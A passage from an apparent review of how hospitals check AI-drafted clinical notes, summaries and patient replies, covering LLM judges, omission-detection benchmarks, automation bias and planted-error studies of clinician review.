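| A privacy or security problem | 4 | 7 | 0 |

The researchers chose half the sample from drafts that an automatic judge had flagged, so the 57 is not an estimate of how often such drafts contain errors.

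The judges missed clinical problems and flagged too many issues of style. They often labelled clear instructions as ambiguous or conflicting. They also missed many breaches of clinic procedure. For example, a clinic might require a nurse to phone any patient who reports chest pain. A draft that offered an appointment next week would break that rule, but a judge could not detect the breach if nobody had written the rule down.

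Past replies supplied some of this local knowledge. The physician assigned 102 specific error labels across the 100 drafts. The first judge matched 30 of them and the second matched 59. If Chen and colleagues had compared only the number of drafts flagged, the second judge would have looked worse, because it flagged 36 and the first flagged 43, while the physician flagged 57.

The second judge still missed 43 of the physician's labels and assigned 75 that the physician had not. Some of those 75 may have been real errors that the physician overlooked. Because the study used one physician's opinion as the reference, it can't separate a judge's mistakes from reasonable disagreement.

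### Mistakes that the writer and the judge share

In the original VeriFact experiment, one model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split them into statements, extracted the facts from the record and judged the result. Chung and colleagues gave it different instructions for each task, but any gap in its medical knowledge would affect all four.

Suppose a cardiologist writes "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the model misreads it as multiple sclerosis. The model might put that diagnosis in the summary and also store it as a fact from the record. The judge would then find that the summary matched the stored fact. The clinicians in the VeriFact study read the original notes, so they could have caught such a mistake, but a hospital relying on the system alone would get no warning.

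Using a judge from a different developer should help. The final VeriFact dataset includes verdicts from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 as well as from Llama models, so researchers can look for errors that one judge missed and another caught. It also includes verdicts from versions of Llama that DeepSeek retrained, but these models may have kept some of Llama's weaknesses.

A vote among several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each detect 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, at least two of them will detect an error 89.6% of the time:

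0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If all three miss the same errors, the vote still detects only 80%. Real judges probably fall in between, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. In MedFactEval, DeepSeek-R1 wrote half of the 60 summaries in the test and was also on a smaller, cheaper panel of three judges.

Rules for comparing doses or dates don't depend on a model's medical knowledge the way model judges do, so they could catch some of the errors that every judge misses. Hospital staff also need to read some of the statements that the software approved. If they investigate only flagged statements, they will find false alarms but miss the errors that the writer and the judge share.

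### When the record is wrong or incomplete

VeriFact treats everything in the patient's record as true, including mistakes that a later note corrects. It removes facts with identical wording, which reduces the effect of copied text, but it counts a reworded copy as separate evidence. The judge receives the date of each note when the software lists facts in time order. This made little difference in the tests, and Chung and colleagues suspect that the judge made little use of timing.

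One remedy is for the software to show the doctor the conflicting entries with their dates instead of choosing between them. For medicines, it could compare the summary with the current medication list as well as with old notes.

The opposite problem arises when a statement is true but the record doesn't contain it. *Reverse Probing* (2026) describes two sets of 100 discharge summaries in which medical experts marked every passage that the account of the hospital stay did not support. Unsupported text made up 7.33% of the doctor-written summaries but only 2.05% of the model-written ones. As with the doctor-written summaries that Chung and colleagues checked, the higher figure doesn't mean the doctors were less accurate.

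Short reference answers cause a similar problem. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) checked models' answers to questions about patients against reference answers. Nearly every statement that the reference answer did not support was supported somewhere in the patient's record.

The label "not addressed" is meant for statements like these, but VeriFact often labels them "not supported", which it also uses for statements that are only partly right. A separate label for contradictions would help doctors see which flags are most urgent.

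A doctor editing a draft may add details from a bedside conversation that are not in any earlier note. Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact to be less accurate on such edited drafts. A hospital could run the check before the doctor starts editing and then mark the additions as the doctor's own. For a visit note, the check should compare the text with the transcript as well as the record.

Some systems also correct the text. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one that rewrites each statement it judges false and checks it again, for up to three rounds. That may suit answers drawn from medical guidelines, where the reference should contain the answer. In a discharge summary, this process could remove a true statement, such as one about a fall that the patient had mentioned only to the doctor. It would be safer to leave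 the statement in place and ask the doctor about it.

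## Finding what a text leaves out

Most of the checks described so far look for evidence in the source for each statement in the draft, so they can't detect what the draft omits. If a patient says she is allergic to penicillin and the summary doesn't mention allergies, VeriFact can still label every sentence "supported", and the next doctor may prescribe penicillin.

A checker could instead look for each part of the source in the draft. It would then have to decide which missing facts belonged in the note, because a good note leaves out most of what people said, including greetings, repetition, family stories and many answers that made no difference. Clinicians often disagree about which facts belong.

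Language models also have trouble detecting gaps in general. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 experiment from outside medicine that gave models an original text and an edited copy. The models found inserted passages with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deleted ones. This is probably because a model draws on relevant parts of its input, and a deleted passage gives it nothing to draw on. Putting a marker at each gap recovered much of the loss, but doing that for a clinical note requires already knowing where the gaps are.

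### Notes with a known gap

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measures how well LLM judges find omissions, using notes known to lack a particular fact. The researchers corrected notes on simulated consultations against the transcripts, then made copies that each differed by one error. In 298 of the resulting 500 pairs, the copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it has something added or altered. The main results use 495 pairs, including 293 omissions.

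Removing a fact completely was difficult because almost a third of the facts in the corrected notes (574 of 1,791) appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because part of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore has three kinds of omission. Of the 293 omissions, 150 remove the fact entirely, 86 leave a fragment of it, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

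The researchers tested eight judge designs, all running on GPT-5.4. The designs combined three choices:

- whether to check only that the transcript supported the note, or also that nothing important was missing
- whether to answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10
- whether to ask once, or ask eight times and combine the answers.

The first measure was how often a judge rated the flawed version of a note below the sound version, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 50%. The eight judge designs got 79% to 94% of pairs right when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when content had been omitted. Even the four designs that included an instruction to look for omissions got only 54% to 63% of the omission pairs right.

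A hospital doesn't have a sound version of each note to compare it with, so detection and false-alarm rates on single notes matter more. Two of the designs that looked for omissions gave yes-or-no answers, and they flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the sound ones. The best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

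### Why changing the prompt did not help

Each of the three choices improved the ranking of pairs slightly. Asking about omissions raised the share of correct rankings by about five percentage points on average, asking for a score instead of a yes or no added another five, and asking eight times added less than four. None of this produced a usable check on single notes. Asking about omissions made the judges more likely to flag any note, so detections and false alarms both rose, while scoring reduced both. Combining eight answers reduces random variation, but it can't identify a fact that all eight missed.

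One change of wording did improve a judge that the researchers use commercially. The judge's original instructions said "omissions are NOT errors", and its detection rate was 16.4%. Deleting that line lowered the rate to 13.1%, while telling the judge to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions raised false alarms on 12.1% of sound notes, or about one in eight. The improved judge ranked only 56% of omission pairs correctly.

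The researchers also used an optimiser called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. It runs a prompt on examples, has a second model read the mistakes and propose a new version, and keeps the versions that score better. In the main test, it chose between versions using 20 consultations. For one checker, the best new prompt raised the share of omission pairs ranked correctly by 5.2 percentage points on those 20, but lowered it by 2.3 points on 47 consultations that the researchers had kept aside. Another prompt gained 7.3 points on the first set and 0.4 on the second. With so few consultations to choose by, the optimiser had probably picked prompts that scored well by chance.

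### More reasoning and a different model

For these results, the GPT-5.4 judge ran with its reasoning turned off and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The researchers chose these settings to match the cost and speed that real monitoring allows. The optimiser tested its prompts under the same limits, so it could propose a procedure that the judge couldn't complete within them.

On the 131 held-out omission pairs, high reasoning effort raised the accuracy of a plain scoring judge from 57.0% to 67.0%, but raised that of a handwritten prompt with eight worked examples only from 63.5% to 64.9%. Judges also improved on added and altered content, so extra reasoning did not close the gap between those errors and omissions.

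The researchers also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with two of the eight prompts. It correctly ranked 95% and 96% of the pairs with added or altered content, but only 55% and 68% of the omission pairs. On single notes, however, Gemini with the better prompt detected 19.1% to 20.5% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 0.9% to 3.6%. None of the eight GPT-5.4 designs performed nearly as well. Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off completely, so some of its advantage may come from reasoning rather than the model itself. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

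### Listing the facts first

The methods that helped most replaced "Is anything missing?" with narrower questions, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" An earlier example of this idea is MED-OMIT, which Elliot Schumacher and colleagues published in 2023. It has a model list the facts in a medical conversation and find those that a summary lacks, then weighs each missing fact by its effect on the diagnoses a doctor would consider. By that measure, leaving out crushing chest pain is serious, but leaving out a penicillin allergy might count for little, because the allergy rarely changes the diagnosis even though it can decide the treatment.

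*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* instead uses the severity scale from the audit by Fox and colleagues, on which a missing penicillin allergy is critical. Its first version works in five steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes facts that are unsupported, duplicated or trivial. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
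3. The judge reads the note and marks each fact as fully recorded, partly recorded or absent.
4. The second model looks again for the absent facts, and can restore one only by quoting the words in the note that record it.
5. The software flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

This version flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the sound ones. It flagged a missing clindamycin allergy in a note that the best of the eight judges had passed.

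The researchers also tried averaging the answers into a single score for how much of the list a note covered, but this detected fewer omissions than the last step's rule about critical facts. On the notes kept aside, at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the average score detected 7.6% of omissions and the rule detected 20.6%. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average, so sound notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%.

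The list alone explains only part of the improvement. Adding it to the prompt of a judge that still gave one score for the whole note raised correct rankings from 57.0% to 63.4%. A simpler form of the method, with a separate yes-or-no answer for each fact, reached 78.6%.

The second version puts the whole procedure into one prompt, which GEPA generated in an early trial. The judge lists the important facts and then checks the note for each one. This failed at first, when the judge had no room to reason. With more room, the judge gave nearly all sound notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

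| | Separate answer for each fact | One prompt that lists and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 72 of 293 (24.6%) | 108 of 293 (36.9%) |
| Sound notes flagged | 3 of 112 (2.7%) | 7 of 112 (6.2%) |
| Notes lacking a critical fact flagged | 60 of 151 (39.7%) | 89 of 151 (58.9%) |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |
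| Model cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 for each run |

The second version detects more, but a doctor learns from its flag only that the note needs rereading. The 36.9% also depends on three runs, which would cost about $0.14. Single runs flagged 38.6% to 41.0% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% to 9.8% of the sound ones.

Neither version can be adjusted much. If the first also flags notes that lack a supporting fact, it detects 59.0% of omissions but flags 35.7% of sound notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. If the second flags only scores below 9, its detection rate drops to 14.3%.

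The first version, like MedFactEval's vote on missing facts, is a poor check for fabrications, so a hospital would need a second checker. The single prompt covers both missing facts and fabrications, and it correctly ranked 97.8% of the pairs with added or altered content.

Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works for the evaluation company Composo, which made both the commercial judge that did badly on omissions and the five-step method that did better. The researchers also used fact lists to build the benchmark, which could favour checkers that work the same way. A cruder fact-listing checker with different prompts ranked pairs about as well (80.1%), so the advantage doesn't depend on Composo's instructions. Fox, a physician, reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which judge had said what, and sided with the five-step method in all of them. No outside clinician has checked the benchmark's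 omissions, although Composo has published the notes and prompts.

### Facts that survive under another heading

Both versions fail when the missing fact appears again elsewhere in the note. The first version flagged none of these 57 notes, and the second flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

Suppose a note omits a penicillin allergy from its allergy list, but the plan still includes "avoid amoxicillin, penicillin allergy". A checker that tests whether the note records the allergy will correctly report that it does, but a doctor in a hurry who looks only at the allergy list will miss it.

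Across the benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 such pairs. It was in the assessment or plan in 37, so a clinician who read the whole note would usually find it. These omissions lose the least information, and a grader could reasonably rate many of them as minor. To catch the dangerous ones, a checker could verify that each fact is in the section where clinicians look for it. The researchers suggest checking section by section but have not tested it.

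### What the rates mean for 1,000 notes

The audit of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues verified an omission in 87 of 565 notes, or 15.4%. At that rate, 154 of 1,000 notes would have an omission and 846 would not. The benchmark's detection and false-alarm rates would then give these results:

| | Separate answer for each fact | One prompt that lists and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 38 | 57 |
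| Sound notes flagged | 23 | 52 |
| Notes with an omission missed | 116 | 97 |

With the single prompt, a clinician would reread 109 flagged notes and find an omission in just over half of them. Of the 891 notes without a flag, 97 (10.9%) would also have an omission. The rate for all notes before the check is 15.4%, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a note is complete.

The example is only illustrative, because the thresholds did not transfer to real scribe notes. The researchers ran both versions unchanged on 261 notes from the audit. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of the others. At those rates, it would flag about 505 of every 1,000 notes, including 374 thought to be sound. The five-step version flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others.

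Real notes omit more facts than the benchmark's corrected notes do. The five-step version found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the alarms counted as false may also be real omissions that the audit missed.

After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, it detected 32.2% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight original judges, with its threshold unchanged, detected 29.9% with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. To use either version, a hospital would first need a set of its own notes that people had checked for omissions to choose a threshold.

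### Incomplete replies to patients

A transcript supplies the facts that a visit note should contain, but a reply to a patient often needs medical knowledge from outside the source. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could recognise incomplete answers to patients' questions. It used 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and 1,281 about general health.

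One study measured how often a language model judge would rate a randomly chosen incomplete answer below a randomly chosen complete one. This figure is called the AUC, and a score of 0.5 is chance. Three models with various prompts scored between 0.49 and 0.66. Clinicians would have had to reread at least 90% of all the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

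Changing the prompt had much the same effect as on clinical notes. When DeLucia and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini worked examples and more detailed instructions, it flagged 57% of the incomplete general answers, up from 39%, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

Fact listing did not help here either. For the questions about prenatal care and mental health, a model wrote a checklist of what each answer should contain and marked the answer against it. The AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 for all three judges. The models tested are fairly old, but the result suggests that fact listing depends on a source for the facts. Without one, a model that hasn't learned that a warning is needed will leave it off the checklist.

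Even when judges and clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, their explanations identified the same main omission only about a quarter of the time, according to a comparison by GPT-5 Mini. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's explanation identified a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's identified missing advice about when to stop exercising and seek care. Software that rewrote the answer based on the judge's explanation would have left out the clinician's warning.

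### Highlighting the source

For a long hospital record, it may be more useful to show a doctor which passages the summary seems to leave out. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system with separate detectors for omissions and unsupported statements. To find omissions, GPT-5-mini grades each source sentence on its importance and on how well the summary covers it. The system then highlights important sentences that the summary covers poorly.

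CARE's novelty is in how it sets the two thresholds. A hospital first chooses a target, for instance that on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions go unhighlighted. The software then tests pairs of thresholds on documents with known omissions, starting with the pair that highlights most and moving to stricter ones. It stops when the data no longer show with 95% confidence that the target is met. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that highlights least. With this target, the method needs at least 19 documents, because a system that just missed the target could still highlight every omission in n documents with a probability of up to 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 19.

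Bedi and colleagues found that CARE highlighted about 90% of omissions, but it also highlighted a lot of other text. For simulated visits, a doctor would have to reread 29% of the conversation. For one set of discharge summaries, the doctor would have to reread 66% of the record, or about 236 sentences per patient.

The target is also an average, so CARE can miss a larger share of omissions in individual documents. Depending on the type, 56% to 94% of the long documents still had at least one omission that CARE did not highlight. The known omissions were also based on GPT-5's labels. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the simulated visits, CARE missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the target.

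In a small randomised study, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with the CARE software. They marked 50.4% of the omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it, an increase that could be due to chance. Including omissions that the software highlighted but the clinicians ignored, the figure with CARE was 79.0%. Reviews took no longer with CARE (11.3 minutes, compared with 11.4). No clinician scored the edited summaries, but in an automatic check, editing had removed omissions to a similar extent with and without CARE.

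## What clinicians catch when they review drafts

Hospitals rely on clinicians to correct errors in drafts, including those that automatic checks miss. Clinicians correct many of them, but in experiments they have also approved drafts with mistakes that could kill a patient. How many errors they catch depends largely on how they review the draft.

### Reading, comparing and signing

A clinician's "review" of a draft can mean reading it to see whether it makes sense, comparing it with its source, or signing it.

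A doctor reading a draft can catch statements that look wrong, such as the temperature of 13.7°C in one of the audited scribe notes, but not a plausible mistake such as the wrong HbA1c in another. To find the wrong HbA1c, the doctor would have to remember what the patient said or check the transcript.

A clinician can find fabrications and distortions by checking each statement in the draft against the source, but also has to check the source against the draft to find omissions. Neither check will reveal a mistake in the source itself.

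Signing a draft records that the clinician accepts responsibility for the text, but it does not detect errors. The signature also doesn't show whether the clinician spent five minutes checking the draft against the transcript or five seconds scrolling through it.

### Four planted errors

In a planted-error study, researchers put known errors into drafts and count how many reviewers correct. Biro and colleagues ran one on replies to patients, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave them 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the replies contained an error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

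- One had a typing mistake in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, although the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Between 13 and 15 of them missed each error or failed to correct it properly, and only five addressed the ketoacidosis. One physician fixed all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error.

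Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited, and 65% to 75% in total left the error in. Four to eight physicians per draft must therefore have edited the reply and still missed the error. A hospital that checked only whether its doctors edited their drafts would have counted those replies as reviewed.

Catching all four errors would have taken more than comparing the drafts with the patients' records. A medication list would help with the misspelled medicine, but the vaccine advice had to be checked against current guidance. For the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, the physician had to recognise the warning signs in the patient's situation. A physician who read the message and formed an opinion before opening the draft might have had a better chance, though the study did not test this.

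*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out that the physicians caught the omissions about as often as the factual errors, whereas LLM judges do far worse on omissions. This only hints that people and models fail differently, because there were so few errors of each type. The physicians also did badly on both types, so their consistency isn't very reassuring.

The messages were simulated and came from patients the physicians had never met. Every physician worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. The results still show that a physician's approval is weak evidence that a reply is safe. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

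### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

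| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms. They could see the image the whole time, so access to the source did not ensure that they judged it independently. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to written notes. The review suggests that fluent text could make the bias worse, but none of the studies it covers tested that directly.

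Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For one of the two groups, that advice contained deliberate errors, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because both groups had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also tested diagnosis rather than the review of drafts.

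Biro and colleagues offer a related explanation for their results. Most of their drafts were sound, and people pay less attention when a system rarely fails. If that is right, doctors may catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch 60% of them, so four errors reach the record. A new version halves the number of flawed drafts to five, but doctors relax and catch only 30%, so 3.5 errors still reach the record. The experiment did not vary how often the drafts were wrong, so the explanation remains unproven.

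### When clinicians search for errors

The clinicians who tested the CARE software had better conditions, because they were looking for omissions and had the source beside the summary. Even so, without the software's help, they found only 50.4% of the omissions.

The three clinicians behind that average differed widely, finding 70%, 63% and 20%. Only 15.2% of the sentences they highlighted were true omissions, according to labels produced by GPT-5. Part of the difference between the clinicians must come from disagreement about what belongs in a summary, but a hospital that relied on one reviewer could have got the one who found 20%.

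The clinicians did no better with unsupported statements. Bedi and colleagues report that, without the software, they removed or rewrote 47% of the summary sentences labeled as hallucinated.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* calls the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound on the share of omissions people find. The clinicians were co-authors of the study, knew there was something to look for, and spent about 11 minutes on each document. A busy doctor is likely to find fewer omissions.

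### What clinicians report and what they change

Many clinicians say they don't fully check every draft. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a large Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Fifty-six of them used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for referral letters and discharge documents. These 56 said they checked an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line before using them.

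By the users' own account, about three in ten documents went into the record without a full check. The true share could be higher, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. Of the 56 users, 36 had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31), although the survey can't show which came first.

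Records of edits don't rely on self-reporting. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports the scribe vendor's figures for 960 notes from the two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, though averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

Many of the changes clinicians make to drafts written by AI scribes concern medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 edits identified, 40.0% involved tests and other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses, with some edits counted in more than one category. Only 7.2% concerned tone or how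 certain a statement sounded.

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a usable dose of an epilepsy drug to take twice a day. In another, "due to" became "likely due to", correcting the kind of overconfidence that LLM judges have sometimes accepted. The study shows that review corrects factual errors, but it doesn't show how many errors review misses, because Guo and colleagues chose notes that clinicians had edited and did not look for errors that remained.

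### What a low edit rate means

The share of words a doctor changes in a draft doesn't show how carefully the doctor reviewed it. Suppose two doctors each change 2% of the words in their drafts. One gets accurate drafts, reads them closely and finds little to correct. The other corrects the spelling of the patient's name and signs without reading the rest. Only a separate check of the signed notes would reveal the difference.

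Counting changed words also doesn't measure how important an edit is. Deleting the false entry "Thumb spica applied" changes 1% of a 300-word note, while rewriting a paragraph in the doctor's preferred style might change 20% without correcting any errors.

In the Davis pilot, ear, nose and throat surgeons gave a perfect quality score to all 26 notes they assessed. Yet in the specialty's 21 notes with editing data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as many as the family doctors did. Those 21 notes may not all have been among the 26, but the surgeons were probably editing the drafts to suit their own writing style.

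An edit rate is more informative when it changes. If a doctor who usually alters a tenth of each note starts signing most notes unchanged, either the drafts have improved or the doctor has stopped reading them. For this reason, the Davis researchers recommend tracking both unedited and heavily edited notes. Someone would still have to compare a sample of the signed notes with their sources to find out which explanation is right.

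### Remembering the visit

Unlike an automatic checker, a clinician who reviews a visit note remembers the visit. This is the best argument against applying the planted-error study's findings to visit notes, because the physicians in that study had only a message to work from.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine about why they edit. Some described drafts that attributed information to the wrong person. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. Another included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss. A checker with only a transcript might find support for both statements because someone did say the words, but a doctor who had been in the room would know whose transplant it was.

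Memory also helps clinicians catch omissions. Several said they often added denials the draft had left out, such as symptoms the patient did not have, because they remembered asking about them.

Evidence from older technology also suggests that review can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of AI drafts may not do as well, because a language model's errors usually read smoothly, while misheard words often look odd.

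*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides a small but encouraging example. At a hospital in Seoul, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, they did the same cases again by editing drafts from a language model. An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

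The physicians had not treated these patients, but they had written a note on each case earlier in the experiment, so they may have remembered that there was no splint. One fabrication is also not nearly enough to estimate a detection rate.

The audit also found six omissions. Many were probably unimportant, because the physicians had left out the same item in 21 of the 36 notes they had written themselves on those cases. Three other emergency physicians, who did not know how each note had been written, gave the unedited drafts an average of 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and the edited ones 4.38. The difference is tiny and the scorers agreed poorly on correctness, but the editing produced no visible gain in accuracy.

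Clinicians also forget details of a visit as time passes. In the Davis pilot, physicians assessed their notes a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the assessments came more than 21 hours after. By then, a doctor who has seen 20 other patients may remember the diagnosis but forget which knee hurt.

Sometimes the reviewer has no memory of the patient to check a draft against. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) make this point in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* about summaries of a patient's whole history, which may cover years of care by different specialists. A doctor often reads such a summary before meeting the patient and can't easily tell a rare but true detail from an invented one. The same applies to a discharge summary if the doctor took over the patient's care that morning, or to a reply if the doctor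 is covering a colleague's messages.

### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested review under these harder conditions at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. The study used 100 hospital stays of four to eight days from December 2023. Each stay had two summaries, one written by the patient's own doctors and one generated by a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

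Ten resident physicians, doctors still in specialist training, edited both versions. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and then three minutes to improve each version, without knowing who or what had written it. Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions in pairs. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons.

The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. The senior doctors found the edited AI versions more complete and rated the two sets about equally overall. But they also judged them on freedom from fabrications and other false entries:

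| Which edited version had fewer false entries? | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The one that began as the doctors' text | 52 (26.0%) |
| The one that began as the model's text | 19 (9.5%) |
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |

In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the doctors' text, the difference was slight. The senior doctors attributed many of the model's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The older models could not process a whole record at once, so the tool had to summarise its own summaries, which often mixed up the order of events. Newer models can process much longer records, so this problem should be less common now.

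Small and colleagues suggest that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the senior doctors rated only the edited versions. The model's text may have contained more errors before editing, and the residents may have removed the same share from both kinds of draft.

Small told Becker's Hospital Review that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". The article, *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, presents the result as an example of that bias. But the residents did not know which text a machine had written. If they trusted the model's text too much, it was more likely because the text read well, and a fluent human author might have had the same effect.

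After the study, NYU Langone added a link from every fact in a summary to the clinical note it came from. It also planned a randomised trial to compare the quality of notes and the time spent writing them between clinicians with and without the tool.

### Whether links and highlights help

Linking each sentence in a draft to its source passage saves reviewers from searching for it, though the passage may not support the sentence. Clinicians like having these links. Parambath and colleagues built a summary in which clicking any sentence opened the original note at the matching line, and 46 medical students, residents and senior physicians gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale.

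The participants said that checking felt quicker and that the links made the summary easier to trust. But Parambath and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found more errors, and greater trust is only useful if reviewers also get better at finding them. One of the researchers works for Abstractive Health, which makes summarisation software.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) measured the performance of eight physicians as they answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients, the physicians had only the record. For others, they also had a model's summary with references to the notes it was based on.

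| | Record only | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Minutes per patient | 10.30 | 9.45 |

Chance could easily explain both differences. When the physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone, and those answers were about as accurate as their answers from the record. But the researchers had not planted errors in the summaries, so the experiment can't show whether the references would have helped anyone catch an error. The references were also at the bottom of the page, and physicians asked for a way to see them without scrolling.

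The CARE study tested highlights more directly. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences when software highlighted suspect ones, compared with 47% without the software. The highlights can't account for the improvement, because the clinicians edited 51% of the hallucinated sentences the software had marked and 58% of those it had missed.

The highlights for omissions did somewhat better. All three clinicians found more omissions with the software, although the overall gain could be due to chance. The clinician who had found only 20% unaided found 33% with the software, still far below the 63% and 70% that the other two found unaided. The clinicians marked only about half of the passages that the software highlighted as possible omissions. Some of the passages they had left unmarked were false alarms, but others were true omissions.

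A hospital could also require doctors to check certain details, such as every new dose, before the software accepts a signature. None of these studies tested that. The requirement might direct doctors' attention to the most dangerous statements, or they might come to confirm doses as automatically as they sign drafts.

Researchers could settle much of this by planting errors in drafts and giving the same drafts to four groups of doctors: one with no aid, one with links, one with highlights and one with required confirmations. They could then count the errors each group corrected, the correct statements it wrongly changed and the minutes it took. Some of the planted errors would need to be omissions, which links can't reveal.

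### The time review takes

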